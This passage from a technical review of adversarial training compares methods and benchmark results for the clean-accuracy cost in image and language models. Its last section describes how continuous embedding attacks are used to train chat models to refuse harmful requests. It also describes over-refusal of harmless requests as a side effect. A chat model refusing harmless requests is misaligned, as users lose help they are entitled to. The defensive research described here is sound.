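Separate normalisation turned a loss of 3.2 points into a gain of 0.4 on ResNet-50. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports a gain of 0.8 points from a re-implementation of the same design. On EfficientNet-B7, however, mixing the images without separate normalisation gained 0.6 points, and AdvProp added only a further 0.1.

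Xie and colleagues suggest that larger networks learn to represent clean and attacked images in similar ways. Consistent with this, running clean images through the auxiliary batch-norm layers, which are meant for attacked images, lowered accuracy by 3.4 points on EfficientNet-B0 but only 1.9 on EfficientNet-B7. Size can't be the whole explanation, because ResNet-200 is also large and still lost accuracy when clean and attacked images shared the same batch-norm layers.

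The gains were larger on unusual photographs. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural images chosen because networks get them wrong, B7's accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.7%. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) also reports a benefit for audio under changed conditions.

### Word embeddings

A language model converts each word or word fragment into a list of numbers called an embedding. Small changes to these numbers may not correspond to any real word, so they are of little use to an attacker, but training on them can still regularise the model.

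*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) perturbs the embeddings while fine-tuning pre-trained models on specific tasks. It takes two or three PGD steps per batch, and each step's backward pass also gives a gradient for the weights. FreeLB averages these gradients into one update, whereas standard PGD training uses only the gradient at the final perturbation. On GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, the overall test score rose from 78.3 to 79.4 for BERT-base and from 88.5 to 88.8 for ensembles of the larger RoBERTa.

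*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) instead adds a penalty like VAT's to the clean loss, using the divergence in both directions. It also adds a proximal term, which keeps the model's predictions close to those from a running average of its earlier weights. The table compares development-set scores for RoBERTa-large. The CoLA score is a correlation multiplied by 100, and the others are accuracies.

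| Task | Training examples | Ordinary | PGD | FreeLB | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,500 | 86.6 | 87.4 | 88.1 | 92.0 |
| CoLA | 8,500 | 68.0 | 69.7 | 71.1 | 70.6 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 96.4 | 96.4 | 96.8 | 96.9 |
| MNLI | 393,000 | 90.2 | 90.5 | 90.6 | 91.1 |

The gains are largest on the smallest tasks, where results are also the least stable. When Zhu and colleagues repeated ordinary fine-tuning on RTE five times, the median accuracy was 85.6 and the standard deviation 1.7.

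SMART's gain on RTE is also weak evidence for adversarial perturbations. With the smaller BERT-base, SMART raised the RTE score from 63.5 to 71.2, but the score was still 70.8 without the adversarial penalty. Either of SMART's two components alone produced nearly the whole gain. The penalty mattered more on MNLI, where SMART scored 85.6, compared with 84.8 without the penalty and 84.5 for ordinary fine-tuning.

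Some later experiments with language models found no gain. *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (2025) penalised the loss gradient with respect to the embeddings and found no harm to ordinary text generation. Training on altered text seems less favourable to clean accuracy than training on altered embeddings. *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (2026) reports a drop of roughly 1–2% in clean accuracy. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) compared models fine-tuned on attacked text with a control trained on the same number of extra, unaltered rows. The changes in clean accuracy ranged from 0.0 to −1.9 points, and every confidence interval included zero. Adversarial training that teaches chat models to refuse harmful requests has a different purpose, and the next section covers its drawbacks.

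### Transfer to new tasks

A robust network can be worse at its original task but a better starting point for another. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained ImageNet networks against ℓ2 attacks with size limits from 0.01 to 5. They then adapted the networks to twelve other image datasets, either by training a new final layer on frozen features or by fine-tuning the whole network. For each dataset, they compared the best robust network with the best ordinary one.

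| Target dataset | New layer, ordinary | New layer, robust | Whole network, ordinary | Whole network, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| Aircraft | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Flowers | 91.8% | 92.1% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
| Mean of all twelve | 68.5% | 73.6% | 86.6% | 87.3% |

The advantage over ordinary pre-training is large with frozen features but averages only about 0.75 points after full fine-tuning, and a third of that average comes from CIFAR-100. The best perturbation budget ε was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most other datasets. After full fine-tuning, a DenseNet-161 pre-trained at ε = 3 did better than an ordinarily pre-trained one on both CIFAR datasets but worse on the five others reported, including by 2.7 points on photographs of pets.

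Image resolution probably explains much of this difference. CIFAR images have to be enlarged for an ImageNet network, so their useful details cover many pixels, and the coarser features of a robust network can still capture them. When Salman and colleagues shrank all the datasets to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again, accuracy on the other datasets changed with the perturbation budget much as it did on CIFAR.

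Among networks trained at ε = 3, those with higher ImageNet accuracy also transferred better. Robustness and source accuracy therefore both seem to help, but a large perturbation budget increases robustness at the expense of source accuracy. Shafahi and colleagues had earlier found that ordinary pre-training gave better clean accuracy on the new task than adversarial pre-training. A different choice of budget could explain the conflict, since the best budget varies so much between datasets.

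### Perturbation size, labels and the clean loss

These methods differ greatly in their settings, and the budgets are not directly comparable across norms and input types.

| Method | Budget | Labelled examples | Clean loss during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM on MNIST | 0.25, ℓ∞ | 60,000 | Half the total weight |
| VAT on MNIST | 2.0 with all labels, ℓ2 | 100 to 60,000 | Weight 1, penalty weight 1 |
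| AdvProp | 1/255 to 6/255, ℓ∞ | 1.28 million | Same weight as attacked loss |
| FreeLB | 0.15 to 0.6 on most tasks, ℓ2 over all embeddings | 2,500 to 393,000 on the tasks above | None |
| SMART | 0.00001, ℓ∞ | 2,500 to 393,000 on the tasks above | Weight 1, penalty weight 1 to 5 |
| Robust pre-training | 0.01 to 5, ℓ2 | 1.28 million, then 2,040 to 75,750 | None at first, then clean loss only |

Small perturbations usually work better. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that change only the perturbation budget, or the budget and the number of attack steps. AdvProp raised EfficientNet-B0's clean accuracy from 77.3% with ordinary training to 77.6% at a budget of 1/255, but lowered it to 77.1% at 4/255. The much larger B7 did slightly better with the stronger attack. In Salman and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet, a wide ResNet-50 went from 77.0% with ordinary training to 77.3%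 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.03, a gain small enough to be noise, then fell to 66.9% at a budget of 3.

Whether a budget is small depends on the data, however. A budget of 0.25 would ruin many photographs but is small for MNIST, where Yang and colleagues found that training digits from different classes are at least 0.737 apart in ℓ∞. VAT on CIFAR-10 is a real exception, because its best budget produced images that Miyato and colleagues described as "on the verge of total corruption".

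In several cases, training on perturbed inputs raises clean accuracy more when labels are scarce, but it can also help when they are plentiful. The most direct test is by Jiang and colleagues, who added SMART to a model already trained on several language tasks and varied the amount of data from SNLI, a sentence-comparison task. The gain was 0.6 points with 549 examples, 0.8 with 5,493, 0.3 with 54,936 and 0.1 with 549,367. On a second task, SciTail, the gain showed no clear trend. AdvProp improved accuracy with 1.28 million labelled images, and its gains were largest on the largest networks. Overfitting fits these results better than the number of labels alone, since a large network can overfit a large dataset. It also fits the result for the wide MNIST network and Kurakin and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial training helps models that overfit and hurts those that underfit.

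Keeping clean images in training matters most at larger perturbation budgets. EfficientNet-B3 reached 78.2% when Xie and colleagues trained it solely on images attacked at a budget of 4/255, compared with 81.7% for ordinary training. Switching to clean images for the last part of training raised this to 81.5%, and the same schedule took B7 to 84.8%, compared with 84.5% for ordinary training. FreeLB improves accuracy without a clean loss term, as does the wide ResNet-50 at a budget of 0.03, if that gain is real. At a budget that small, the attacked input is almost the same as the clean one, so adding a separate clean loss makes little difference.

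## The measured accuracy cost and methods that reduce it

Adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy at the perturbation budgets researchers use to test defences. The size of the drop depends on the dataset and on the ordinary model used for comparison. For the leading CIFAR-10 network, it ranges from about one percentage point to nearly six.

### Leaderboard figures

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs AutoAttack on every network it lists. Because AutoAttack is the same each time, a defence can overfit to it. The leaderboard therefore also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which researchers design against a particular defence, and reports the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

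*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust networks from the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table combines that comparison with the leaderboard's figures. The robust accuracies in the first and third rows are the lowest known, and the other two come from AutoAttack alone.

| Dataset and budget | Leading robust network, clean | Leading robust network, robust | Best ordinary model, clean |
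|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

Clean and robust accuracy have risen together. On the same leaderboard, the 2018 network of Mądry and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 87.14% and a robust accuracy of 44.04%. The leading CIFAR-10 entry is 6.5 points higher on clean images and almost 30 points higher under attack. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of the listed robust networks rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024. As of July 2026, the newest entries were from 2024. The newer methods described below were tested separately, mostly on much smaller networks.

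### Which ordinary model to compare with

The best ordinary models differ from the robust ones in design and training data as well as adversarial training, so Bunzel also compared robust networks with ordinary networks of the same architecture. The table gives the robust networks' average shortfall in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

| Dataset and budget | All robust networks, against the best ordinary model | Ten most robust, against the best ordinary model | Robust networks, against the same architecture |
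|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 12.0 | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 7.7 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 29.5 | 21.2 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 17.9 | 13.1 | 8.5 |

The last column gives the closest estimate of the effect of adversarial training itself, because it covers only the 90 networks whose exact architecture has a published ordinary result. For most of the others, Bunzel used a similar architecture as a stand-in, and at least one of those comparisons is wrong. The leading CIFAR-100 entry is listed as 20.21 points below its stand-in, which implies an ordinary accuracy of 95.34%, but that is the stand-in's accuracy on CIFAR-10. A commonly used ordinary Wide ResNet gets 80.75% on CIFAR-100, so the real gap for the leading network is probably closer to six points than to twenty.

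Part of the 13-point ImageNet gap between the robust networks and the best ordinary models reflects training data that the robust networks never had. Bunzel tried to exclude models trained on extra data, but the best ImageNet figure, 91.0%, still belongs to CoCa, which its developers pre-trained on billions of images.

RobustBench lists an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 at 94.78% on CIFAR-10, while Bunzel uses 96.0% for the same architecture. The leading robust network is 1.1 points below the first figure and 2.3 below the second, but it is much larger than a WideResNet-28-10 and was trained with 300 million generated images. Those images would probably also improve an ordinary network of the same size, as extra unlabelled images improved Carmon and colleagues' ordinary network. The accuracy lost at the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard is therefore likely to be more than one or two points, though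 nobody appears to have trained the ordinary network needed to measure it.

### Gains that disappear under a stronger attack

Some leaderboard gains come from weak evaluation. MeanSparse is an operator that developers add to a robust network after training. It flattens small variations of each internal feature around its average, on the theory that these variations help attackers more than they help the classifier. The table gives RobustBench figures for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with and without MeanSparse.

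| Network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse hardly changed clean accuracy and appeared to improve robustness under AutoAttack. The adaptive attack replaces the flat parts of the operator with a smooth approximation when it computes gradients. Under that attack, all three networks were less robust with MeanSparse than without it. This is a mild form of the gradient masking described earlier.

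The leading networks on ImageNet and for ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10 also use MeanSparse. Their robust accuracies, 62.12% and 87.28% respectively, come from AutoAttack, which overstated robustness by two to three points in the three cases above, so both are best read as upper estimates.

### The trade-off curve

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ExGrad*, traced out a curve by training a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with several values of β, the weight of the TRADES penalty. They used ε = 8/255 and averaged three runs.

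| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, β = 3 | 84.94% | 50.23% | 47.51% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.21% | 52.33% | 49.53% |
| TRADES, β = 9 | 82.40% | 53.12% | 49.88% |
| PGD training | 83.00% | 53.41% | 49.12% |

Raising the penalty weight β from 3 to 6 increased robust accuracy by two points and reduced clean accuracy by 0.7 points. Raising it from 6 to 9 reduced clean accuracy by another 1.8 points and increased robust accuracy by less than 0.4. The 0.7-point loss is uncertain, because clean accuracy at β = 3 had a standard deviation of 1.84 points across the runs. Still, each additional point of robust accuracy clearly requires a larger loss of clean accuracy as the penalty grows.

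The perturbation budget has a larger effect. *MemLoss* (Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2025) trained a ResNet-18 with TRADES at three budgets and tested each model with AutoAttack at its training budget. β was 6 for the largest budget and 5 for the others.

| Budget | Clean | Loss against ordinary training | Robust at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 94.52% | – | – |
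| ℓ2, 128/255 | 87.41% | 7.1 points | 68.99% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 82.85% | 11.7 points | 48.84% |
| ℓ∞, 12/255 | 73.35% | 21.2 points | 32.77% |

Increasing the ℓ∞ budget by half nearly doubled the loss of clean accuracy, so a figure for the accuracy lost to adversarial training means little without the budget.

These curves also help in judging methods meant to reduce the accuracy cost. If a method raises clean accuracy but lowers robust accuracy, a smaller β may have the same effect. A method improves the trade-off only if it reaches a combination of clean and robust accuracy that changing β or the budget cannot.

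### Limiting excess margin

Adversarial training can push the decision boundary further from an image than the budget requires. Suppose an image is 6/255 from the boundary in the direction of the attack, and training with a budget of ε = 8/255 moves the boundary out to 20/255. Any image of the other class 15/255 away in that direction is now misclassified, and the last 12/255 of margin does not improve robust accuracy at that budget.

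Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli developed helper-based adversarial training (HAT) to stop the boundary from moving too far. It starts with the TRADES loss and the usual alteration δ, then adds a helper example at x + 2δ, twice as far from the image. The helper is labelled with the class that an ordinarily trained network predicts at x + δ, which is usually the wrong class for the original image. The network learns to keep its prediction for alterations up to 8/255 and to change it by 16/255, which encourages a boundary somewhere in between.

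Mahdi and colleagues compared HAT with other methods on a ResNet-18 at ε = 8/255 under AutoAttack. Their own method, MemLoss, can be added to TRADES or HAT.

| Training | Clean, CIFAR-10 | Clean, CIFAR-100 | Clean, SVHN | Robust, CIFAR-10 | Robust, CIFAR-100 | Robust, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.52% | 74.15% | 95.72% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| PGD training | 84.16% | 54.94% | 92.23% | 45.83% | 21.04% | 41.76% |
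| TRADES | 82.85% | 54.26% | 90.49% | 48.84% | 21.98% | 49.65% |
| HAT | 84.35% | 55.99% | 91.79% | 47.41% | 21.74% | 51.13% |
| MemLoss with TRADES | 83.08% | 56.81% | 90.10% | 49.79% | 24.24% | 51.58% |
| MemLoss with HAT | 85.51% | 59.84% | 91.40% | 49.24% | 22.76% | 51.71% |

On CIFAR-10, HAT gained 1.5 points of clean accuracy over TRADES and lost 1.4 points under attack. Some of that difference comes from a smaller penalty, since HAT used β = 2.5 and TRADES used 5. The trade-off is still better than the one Ye and colleagues got by lowering β from 6 to 3, which gained 0.7 points and lost 2.0, although they used a different network. On SVHN, HAT beat TRADES on both measures. The helper examples therefore probably improve the trade-off by about a point.

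On RobustBench, HAT reached 86.86% clean and 57.09% robust accuracy with a small PreActResNet-18 and one million generated images. Another method from 2021, with the same architecture and number of generated images, reached 83.53% and 56.66%. On the larger WideResNet-28-10, HAT's advantage in clean accuracy shrank from 3.3 points to 0.8. Different teams trained these networks with different settings, so the helper examples may not account for the whole difference in either case.

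MemLoss keeps the adversarial example made for each image in the previous epoch. It penalises differences between the network's predictions for that example and the clean image, more heavily when the network gives the old example's true class a low probability. Mahdi and colleagues proposed this because, in a small two-dimensional problem, training on one epoch's examples made the network misclassify some from the epoch before. MemLoss still attacks the current network at every step, so the old examples supplement new ones, unlike the fixed training sets in the first section. They helped most on CIFAR-100, where TRADES gained more than two points on both measures. The team chose each network's checkpoint by its PGD accuracy on the test images, which makes all the figures slightly optimistic but should affect the comparison less.

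### Weaker attacks near the boundary

MMA training gives each image its own budget, on the idea that a fixed budget works poorly for images near the boundary. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, tested a simpler version of this idea. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD at 8/255 and picked out boundary images, which the network classified correctly but misclassified under an attack of only 0.8/255. They then reduced the training attack on these images to 0.8/255 or removed it.

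Weakening the attack on boundary images improved clean accuracy and hardly changed robust accuracy. Weakening it on all the other images made the network much less robust. Wang and colleagues conclude that strong perturbations of boundary images act as noise, which complicates the decision boundary without improving robustness.

Ding and colleagues' analysis supports this, because raising the output margin at 8/255 does not necessarily move the boundary away from an image only 0.8/255 from it. But much of the result may be due to the small size of the group. In Ding and colleagues' network trained at the same budget, about 17% of test images were classified correctly but were not safe at 4/255. If their distances from the boundary were spread evenly, only 3 or 4% of all images would be within 0.8/255. Changing the attack on so few images could not affect robust accuracy much, whatever they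 contributed to training.

The final method, robust alignment adversarial training (RAAT), combines weaker attacks on boundary images with an extra smoothness term. To compute this term, the program makes two randomly shifted or mirrored versions of an image and attacks both. It then mixes the two attacked images and penalises the network if its prediction for the mixture differs from its predictions for the two clean versions, mixed in the same proportion.

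Wang and colleagues prove that this term penalises second and higher derivatives but not the slope, so predictions may change as long as they change at a constant rate. Their proof lets the attack budget shrink to zero, which removes the attack. With a nonzero budget, the term as they define it compares predictions on attacked inputs with predictions on clean ones, so it penalises even a linear function if the attack changes the output. In practice, the term therefore also discourages steep slopes, much as TRADES does.

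### Steadier change along the attack

Two of the same researchers, Wang and Liu, had earlier penalised uneven change more directly in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025). They began by comparing a PGD-trained ResNet-18's class scores for each test image before and after a PGD attack. On average, the scores changed less when the attack succeeded than when it failed. The opposite was true of an ordinarily trained network under random noise.

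They infer that adversarial training has over-learned the failures, making the network so insensitive around these images that the perturbations no longer help to place the boundary. A simpler explanation is that the images start with different output margins, and those with larger margins can withstand larger changes in scores before they are misclassified. The measurement would then reflect these starting margins and would not show that the network had over-learned any of the images.

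The method itself doesn't depend on the explanation. Robust perception adversarial training (RPAT) takes the clean image x, the attacked image x′ and the point halfway between them, x̃. With z for the vector of class scores, it adds to the usual adversarial loss a multiple of the mean square of

$$\frac{z(\tilde x)-z(x)}{1/2}-\frac{z(x')-z(\tilde x)}{1/2}\;=\;2\,\big(2z(\tilde x)-z(x)-z(x')\big)$$

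This expression is zero when the scores change at a constant rate. Suppose the true class has a score of 4 at the clean image, 3 halfway and 0 at the attacked image. The score falls by 1 in the first half and by 3 in the second, so the expression equals 4 and contributes 16 before averaging. If the score were 2 halfway, the penalty would be zero, although the total drop would be the same. RPAT is therefore a curvature penalty, related to CURE and LLR, but it acts on the scores instead of the loss and measures curvature over the whole length of the attack.

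Both papers used the same baseline results for a ResNet-18 at ε = 8/255, so their results are easy to compare. Consistency training in the table is an existing method that trains a model to make similar predictions on attacked versions of two random crops of an image. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
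|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 82.92% | 46.74% | 56.56% | 25.02% |
| PGD training with RPAT | 83.20% | 48.00% | 58.22% | 24.88% |
| RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% | 58.53% | 25.65% |
| Consistency training | 83.42% | 47.72% | 58.53% | 25.39% |
| Consistency training with RPAT | 84.12% | 48.98% | 60.33% | 26.31% |

RPAT and RAAT both improve on PGD training and perform almost equally on CIFAR-10. RAAT's lead over consistency training is about 0.3 points or less on every measure, similar to the variation between runs. Adding RPAT to consistency training gives a clearer gain of 0.7 to 1.8 points. On Tiny ImageNet, the same combination raised clean accuracy from 46.54% to 49.74% and robust accuracy from 17.60% to 18.84%. But when combined with MART, a method that gives extra weight to misclassified images, RPAT lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.5 points and raised accuracy under attack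 by only 0.3 points.

The teams also added their methods to ReBAT, a stronger baseline that averages the weights over training. With a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, RPAT raised clean accuracy from 85.25% to 86.76%, and robust accuracy moved from 54.78% to 54.97%. With a PreActResNet-18, adding RAAT to ReBAT took clean accuracy from 82.09% to 82.76%, and robust accuracy went from 50.72% to 51.65%.

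It is less certain how much RAAT improves on the older method, RPAT. Wang and Liu report 82.63% and 51.00% for RPAT on ReBAT with the PreActResNet-18, while the later paper lists what appears to be the same method at 82.27% and 50.75%. This difference amounts to much of RAAT's claimed lead over RPAT.

### Weighting the gradients

Ye and colleagues change how training combines the gradients of the loss terms, without changing the terms themselves. They build on adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). Before computing each update, AWP shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss on the attacked images. It then computes the gradient at the shifted weights and applies the update to the original ones, which favours solutions where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly.

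ExGrad computes three gradients for each batch:

1. the gradient of the loss on clean images
2. the gradient of the loss on attacked images
3. the AWP gradient, for attacked images at shifted weights.

ExGrad then takes a tiny trial step along each gradient, measures how the output margins of the attacked images change, and restores the model's weights. It uses these measurements to predict the effect of any combination of the gradients and chooses the best one, counting images with small or negative margins most heavily. The combination's three coefficients must add up to 1, and the length of the coefficient vector can't exceed a limit R. Coefficients may be negative, so ExGrad can subtract a gradient as well as ignore it.

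The coefficient of the clean gradient was almost always negative. At R = 0.8, it was below zero for 58% of batches in the first epoch and soon for nearly all of them. Training was still not working against clean accuracy, because the two other gradients also point partly in the direction of the clean one, and the negative coefficient removed only some of this overlap. Late in training at R = 0.8, the combined update had a positive component along the clean gradient, averaging 0.73 of its length.

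The results for the Wide ResNet used in the β comparison are:

| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 82.62% | 56.48% | 51.07% |
| ExGrad, R = 0.8 | 83.75% | 56.51% | 51.25% |
| ExGrad, R = 1.0 | 81.19% | 58.95% | 50.71% |
| ExGrad, R = 1.2 | 79.77% | 59.23% | 49.96% |

At R = 0.8, ExGrad gained 1.1 points of clean accuracy over AWP with about the same robustness. Larger values of R raised accuracy under PGD by almost three points but lowered it under AutoAttack. ExGrad selects updates by their effect on PGD examples, so a larger R seems to make the model's robustness more specific to that attack. Of the three settings, R = 1.2 had the highest accuracy under PGD and the lowest under AutoAttack, so it would have looked the most robust if only PGD had been reported.

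The same problem affects the team's main evidence that subtraction matters. They fixed the clean coefficient at 0.1, 0, −0.1 and −0.2 and let the other coefficients adapt. As it decreased, accuracy under PGD rose steadily from 55.5% to 57.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 84.9% to 81.2%. Without AutoAttack figures for these networks, the rise could be another case of fitting to PGD.

The strongest evidence for ExGrad comes from CIFAR-100. At R = 0.8, its clean accuracy was 57.80%, compared with 53.96% for AWP, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 27.53%, compared with 25.78%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet at ε = 4/255, ExGrad also beat AWP on both measures. Compared with plain PGD training on that subset, it was 0.6 points more robust but 2.3 points less accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-10 with a larger Wide ResNet, its clean accuracy was 0.8 points lower than AWP's and its accuracy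 under attack was 0.5 points higher, so it exchanged clean accuracy for robustness without improving the trade-off. Each epoch took 45% longer than with AWP. As in Mahdi and colleagues' experiments, the team selected checkpoints by PGD accuracy on the test images.

### Generated images and larger networks

The largest gains have come from more training images. A diffusion model trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images generates millions of new ones, which are added to the robust network's training set. RobustBench does not count these as extra data, since the diffusion model was trained on no outside images. The new images are variations on the existing ones, and they suit adversarial training because robust networks otherwise overfit badly. The table gives CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255, using the lowest known robust accuracy for each network.

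| Network | Added images | Year | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | None | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million generated | 2021 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | Real images from outside CIFAR-10 | 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million generated | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
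| WideResNet-82-8 | 300 million generated | 2024 | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Clean accuracy rises by 8 points and robust accuracy by 13.5 from the first row to the fifth, with the same architecture. The remedies that changed only the training method mostly gained one or two points on CIFAR-10. The trade-off at a fixed architecture therefore depends much more on data than on the choice of loss, as the work on sample size would predict.

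The quality of the generated images seems to matter more than their number. The 2021 networks trained with one million and 100 million images had almost the same clean accuracy. The 2023 network used only 50 million images, but from a better generator, and gained 4.5 points on both measures. Training settings also changed between the papers, so the better generator may not explain the whole gain.

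A new loss made little difference when the architecture and amount of generated data were the same. In 2023, a WideResNet-28-10 trained with 20 million generated images reached 92.44% clean and 67.31% robust accuracy. In 2024, a method with a modified form of the TRADES divergence reached 92.16% and 67.73% with the same architecture and number of images. Its clean accuracy was about 0.3 points lower and its robust accuracy about 0.4 points higher.

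Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the two networks in the last rows. They fitted formulas that predict robust accuracy from the size of the network, the number of training images and the quality of the generated ones. They found that earlier leading networks had used more computation than their robustness required, and by balancing size and data better they beat the previous record with about 20% less training computation. But the formulas also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. From a small test with people, they estimated that human accuracy has a similar ceiling, because an attack of 8/255 sometimes changes a CIFAR-10 image so much that its original label no longer fits. The classes really do overlap for those images, so more data cannot separate them.

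Combining two trained networks can also recover clean accuracy. MixedNUTS, on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, mixes the predictions of an ordinary ResNet-152 with those of a robust WideResNet-70-16 trained on 50 million generated images. Its clean accuracy is 95.19%, and its robust accuracy under an adaptive attack is 69.71%. The 2023 network in the table, which has the same architecture and amount of data as the robust network in the mixture, reaches 93.25% and 70.69%. The mixture is about two points more accurate on clean images and about one point less accurate under attack, but every prediction requires running two large networks.

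### Refusals in chat models

In the results in the previous section, language models that classify text lost about two points of clean accuracy or less. A chat model writes open-ended answers, so a single accuracy figure can't measure its loss in performance. Developers instead check whether it scores lower on tests of knowledge and reasoning, and whether it refuses harmless requests.

The attacker in this setting adds text to a harmful request to make the model comply. Searching for such text during training is slow, because words can't change in small steps. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) instead perturbs the embeddings of the request, using gradient steps as FreeLB does. Training then makes a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely at the perturbed embeddings, while a separate loss on ordinary conversations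 preserves the model's usefulness. On models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, this training also protected against attacks written in real text.

A model that refused everything would satisfy the part of the objective on harmful requests. The loss on ordinary conversations has to prevent this, just as the clean loss in TRADES prevents a constant prediction. A question about killing a stalled computer process may have embeddings close to those of a question about killing a person. If the embedding budget is large enough that the region around the harmful question includes the harmless one, training the model to refuse throughout that region teaches it to refuse both.

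Multiple-choice tests, which usually present questions without chat formatting, can miss this kind of damage. Xhonneux and colleagues found that an earlier adversarially trained chat model kept good scores on such tests but refused many harmless requests sent as ordinary chat messages.
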